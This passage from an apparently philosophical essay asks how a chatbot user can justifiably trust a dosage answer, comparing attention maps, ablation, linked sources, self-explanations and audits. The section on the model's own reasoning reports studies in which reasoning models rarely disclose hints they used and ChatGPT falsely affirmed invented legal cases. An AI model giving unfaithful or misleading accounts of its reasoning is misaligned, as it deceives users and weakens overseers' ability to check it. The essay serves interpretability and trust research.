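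Peters explicitly denies that reliability alone warrants trust. Developers must also provide explanations that are "sufficiently faithful" and complete, to a standard that may depend on the stakes. They should test those explanations, for example by masking the highlighted features to see whether performance falls, and by comparing several methods. A raw attention map has not passed such tests.

The neuroradiologist's colleagues can also see the plaques for themselves. When she points to them, she gives her colleagues evidence about the patient that would be good even if she had reached her diagnosis by a hunch. A heatmap gives this kind of evidence only to a user who can read the highlighted line.

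Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, uses the comparison with experts to defend post-hoc explanations, which a separate method constructs for an already trained model. Experts often make good decisions but describe their reasoning inaccurately. Oh cites studies in which the reasons experts reported often differed from what they had attended to. Oh argues that an approximate explanation can still support scientific knowledge if researchers state its limits and test what it suggests. For example, a highlighted feature in a medical model might suggest a hypothesis about a disease, which researchers could then check against other evidence.

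That is a reasonable defence of how scientists use these methods, but Oh explicitly excludes generative models, proprietary systems and methods that do no better than random highlighting. It therefore offers little to someone using a commercial chatbot to decide how many tablets to take. She also has only one answer to go on, with no research programme in which a misleading explanation would eventually come to light.

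### Whether this answer is one of the failures

The main objection to relying on a success rate is that a user can't tell from it whether a particular answer is wrong. A reliabilist can reply that the user should rely on the rate for questions like hers. She should, but someone has to discover that the chatbot is weak on a topic, such as children's doses, before anyone can publish a rate for it. Even then, if the chatbot gets 68 out of 100 questions about children right, a parent won't know whether the answer she received is wrong.

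*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares a model that offers predictions without explanations to an oracle. People can believe an oracle only for outside reasons, such as its record or what they know about its training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want researchers to rely instead on the content of a model's internal explanation, and they set a demanding standard for describing it. An account is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. The accounts "it read six and multiplied by 200" and "it remembered this brand's limit" both give 1,200 mg, but at most one matches the chatbot's actual steps.

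Such a complete account would help the user a great deal, but researchers can't yet routinely produce one for a large chatbot's answers. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, propose a more practical condition they call epistemic access. Users must be able in practice to inspect, question and contest the basis of an output. They should be able to tell whether the evidence supports each claim, see why the system selected its sources, and challenge or correct the answer.

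Karnatak and colleagues treat access as one of three necessary conditions, in addition to accuracy. The second is humility, meaning that the system signals its limits and keeps doing so when the user presses it. The third is that the system takes people's knowledge and needs seriously, whoever they are. They describe a medical benchmark in which a psychiatrist got detailed guidance on safely reducing a medication dose, while a patient with the same problem got a generic referral. Doing well on one condition does not make up for failing another.

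A link to a source doesn't automatically provide epistemic access. Karnatak and colleagues discuss a test of three legal research tools that cite their sources. Depending on the tool, 17% to 33% of queries produced hallucinations. Some citations were invented, but others were real cases that didn't support the claim. A lawyer can reject an invented case as soon as she fails to find it, but to reject a real one she has to read it, work out whether the passage is binding, and compare it with the answer.

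Epistemic access would be too strong a condition on every justified belief, since the owner of a well-tested thermometer can justifiably believe a reading without any way to contest it. Karnatak and colleagues apply the condition mainly to high-stakes professional work, where it's much more plausible. It also doesn't require anyone to see attention weights. A leaflet with the right line marked and an easy way to correct the chatbot would mostly meet the condition.

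Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept much of computational reliabilism but think it ignores the person reading the output. If a robot's screen displays "door, 100%", a newcomer may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. Forming beliefs from the same display can therefore be reliable for one person and unreliable for another. They also argue that the required reliability rises with the stakes. Someone who remembers that her bank opens on Saturdays can rely on her memory if a mistake would cost her a small fine, but should check first if a mistake would be disastrous. A 95% reliable chatbot might be good enough to settle an argument about a medicine but not to justify taking it.

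### The model's account of its own reasoning

When a user asks a chatbot how it reached its answer, which seems to be the easiest way to find out, the reply is more testimony from the source the user is trying to check. The chatbot might say, for example, that it used the line limiting adults to six tablets. Karnatak and colleagues recount that one of the two American lawyers who filed invented cases from ChatGPT in *Mata v. Avianca* had asked it whether the cases were real, and it reaffirmed that they were.

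*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model's explanations of itself are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. They are also hard to test, because the same model can give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same prompt, so a single matching explanation proves little. Asking for an explanation may also change how the model reaches its answer.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning could be more informative than an explanation written afterwards, because the answer may depend on it. A common test is to put a hint in the question and, if the model uses it, check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a result by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which reasoning models revealed their use of hints in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites an evaluation by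 Young (2026) of 12 open-weight models, whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted a model's faithfulness better than size did.

A model may also disclose only some of the influences on its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the leaflet user's file ended with a stranger's comment recommending 1,200 mg, and the chatbot treated the comment as helpful, its written reasoning might never mention the comment.

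A model's explanations of its answers contain some information about its behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured whether a model's explanation of one answer helped other models predict its answers to related questions. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and, for the best models, corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But there were still clear failures. In a dilemma about whether a car should swerve, one model's choice no longer fitted its explanation after the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

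A self-explanation is more useful to a user if she treats it as a prediction she can test. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) prompts models for an edit to the input that would change their answer, then tests whether it does. If the chatbot's explanation is that it would have answered 800 mg if the leaflet had allowed four tablets, the user can edit the leaflet to allow four and ask again in a new conversation.

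### When interpretation counts as evaluation

Researchers can also study a model's internals themselves. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that such findings can help evaluate a model, alongside its test scores, if they meet scientific standards. The findings must be falsifiable, meaning an experiment could show them to be wrong; reproducible, meaning they hold up across repeated runs and on unfamiliar inputs; and predictive, meaning researchers can use them to predict what the model will do in cases nobody has tried.

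Suppose a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male, and researchers find a neuron that controls this choice. If all the doctors in the training data were men, the neuron might represent doctors or it might represent men. It would show that the model chose the gender because of the profession only if it represented doctors. Researchers would have to test sentences that break the pattern to find out which.

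Lee and colleagues rate attention as failing all three standards. Their only support is an argument by Leavitt and Morcos (2020) that attention heatmaps often help people form intuitions without stating a testable claim. That criticism is fair for a heatmap shown to a user with no explanation of what the colours imply, but the rating is too harsh for attention in general. Researchers have falsified claims about attention many times, for example by removing the most attended word and finding that the decision stayed the same. Reproducibility is mixed, since retraining left the attention weights much the same on one task and changed them a lot on another. AT2 did well at using attention to predict how removing a passage would affect new answers.

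The rating therefore fits raw attention maps but not methods that use experiments to learn which attention heads matter. Lee and colleagues rate probes more highly, as reproducible, but probes trained to detect errors on one dataset have failed on others.

### Six forms of access compared

A useful form of access should reflect what produced the answer, or at least reliably accompany true answers. It should have been tested on the model and subject in question, and it should stay informative when developers train the model further. It shouldn't depend on the model's own testimony, and the user should be able to understand it. The table applies these criteria to six forms of access.

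| Form of access | Shows what produced the answer? | Tested on this model and subject? | Survives further training? | Independent of the chatbot's word? | Usable by an ordinary user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention map | Unreliably | Rarely | No guarantee | Yes | Easy to view, hard to interpret |
| Error signal with known error rates | No, and it needn't | Yes, within the range tested | Only if testers repeat the test | Yes | Yes, as a plain frequency |
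| Attribution checked by ablation | Partly, by showing influence | Yes, if run on this answer | Yes, if rerun | Yes | Usually with help |
| Linked source | Not necessarily | Unnecessary if she checks the claim herself | The source does, but the choice of source may not | Yes, if someone else wrote it | If she can read and judge it |
| The chatbot's own explanation | Sometimes | Rarely | Poorly under some training | No | Very easily |
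| Expert audit | Sometimes | Yes, if it covers both | Only if auditors repeat it | Yes | Yes, as a summary she has reason to trust |

Further training can change what a sign such as an attention map indicates about a model. Zhong and colleagues used training that made attention maps look more sensible to people, but on one dataset the maps were still a poor guide to what the model relied on. A developer who rewarded a chatbot for reassuring maps could get the same result by accident. Written reasoning can also become less faithful without any intention to mislead. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites experiments in which rewarding only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady.

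An error signal can lose its value in a similar way. Chuang and colleagues used a detector to choose among possible continuations. If a commercial chatbot did the same, nearly all its finished answers would have good scores, including the remaining false ones, so the score would probably separate true answers from false ones less well. Testers would have to measure the detector's error rates again on the chatbot people use.

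Ablation is less vulnerable because it is an experiment on the current model. It can show that the dosage line influenced this answer, whatever training did to the attention weights, but not that the line supports the answer. With a linked source, a user can read the line and check whether it supports the answer. If it does, the user doesn't need to know whether the chatbot used the line or answered from memory and found the link afterwards.

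The forms of internal access that are easiest to use are also easy to overrate. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) notes that researchers often use an explanation's plausibility to measure how well non-experts can understand it, but a plausible heatmap or self-explanation can still misrepresent the model. Karnatak and colleagues call the result misinformed deference, in which people attend carefully to a misleading sign of reliability. Telling these people to study the heatmap more closely would not help them.

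### Who can inspect what

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, read its attention weights and hidden states, and remove parts of its input or alter its internal values. But if a company releases the weights without disclosing the training text, nobody outside the company can check whether that text included an old leaflet for the same medicine. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) distinguishes among access to a model, release of its parameters and code, documentation of its training, and the ability to retrain it.

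The user of a commercial chatbot normally sees only what the company displays. She can't check whether a heatmap shows the model's real attention weights or whether those weights explain anything. Outsiders can still run experiments on the outputs. The measure of written reasoning in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, for example, needs only a model's programming interface. But the attention-based detectors, truth probes and J-lens all need internal values, which only the company and people it authorizes can read. Karnatak and colleagues conclude that when a company can't disclose such details, nobody should present its system as trustworthy for high-stakes use unless the company offers alternative audits, summaries of the evidence or ways to contest an answer.

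Experts who inspect a model's internals can discover things that ordinary testing misses. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. A heatmap highlighting the label would show that it mattered, but not why CLIP followed the writing instead of the fruit. Researchers found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar ones easy to predict. This kind of investigation takes far more work than making a heatmap, but its results apply to many future outputs and other people can use them.

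Most users will therefore depend on someone else to inspect the system. Schmidt and Blatt think this calls for certifiers, institutions that test systems against recognised standards and are themselves open to criticism. Certifiers would need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, a list of a system's main parts, the design choices behind it, the problems its developers expect and what they have done about them. The European Union's AI Act already requires technical documentation for general-purpose models. Certifiers should also study how people use the system, in something like a clinical trial. An audit of the chatbot alone could show that it was 95% accurate without showing that users trusted its heatmap most when the chatbot was wrong.

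A certificate is itself testimony, so it doesn't satisfy anyone who insists on reasons that don't rest on any testimony. But it has advantages over the chatbot's own account. The certifier has a reputation to lose, other experts can repeat its tests, and journalists can expose its mistakes. Schmidt and Blatt link the reasonableness of trusting certifiers to free speech for this reason. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, also want systems to demonstrate their competence and make their claims open to refutation.

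### Access to the dosage answer

If the user can read the leaflet, a link to the dosage line is the best form of access, because she can check the answer herself. Inspecting the chatbot's internals could not give her a better reason to trust the answer in so little time. She should also look for exceptions, because the linked line might be accurate and still not apply to her.

If she can't read the language, she could combine an audit with an experiment of her own. Suppose independent auditors tested the current chatbot on 1,000 such questions. In each case they also changed the number of tablets in the leaflet and asked again in a new conversation. These are their invented results:

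| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed to match the edit | 900 | 15 |
| Answer did not change to match | 60 | 25 |

The user follows the link and changes the numeral 6 to 4, and the chatbot's answer changes from 1,200 mg to 800 mg. In the audit, the chatbot was right 96% of the time overall. It was right on 900 of the 915 answers that passed this test, or about 98%, and on 60 of the 85 that failed, or about 71%. If her answer had stayed at 1,200 mg, she should have asked a pharmacist. She can run the test without seeing the model's internals, but she must trust the auditors.

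Suppose the 15 wrong answers that passed the test all missed a lower limit for people over 65, and the user is 70. The 98% figure then includes many people whose situation is simpler than hers. Auditors who had studied the chatbot's mistakes could warn her that it misses this limit, and she could ask someone who reads the language to look for one. A heatmap would help only if the auditors had also found that it looked different when the chatbot missed the limit.
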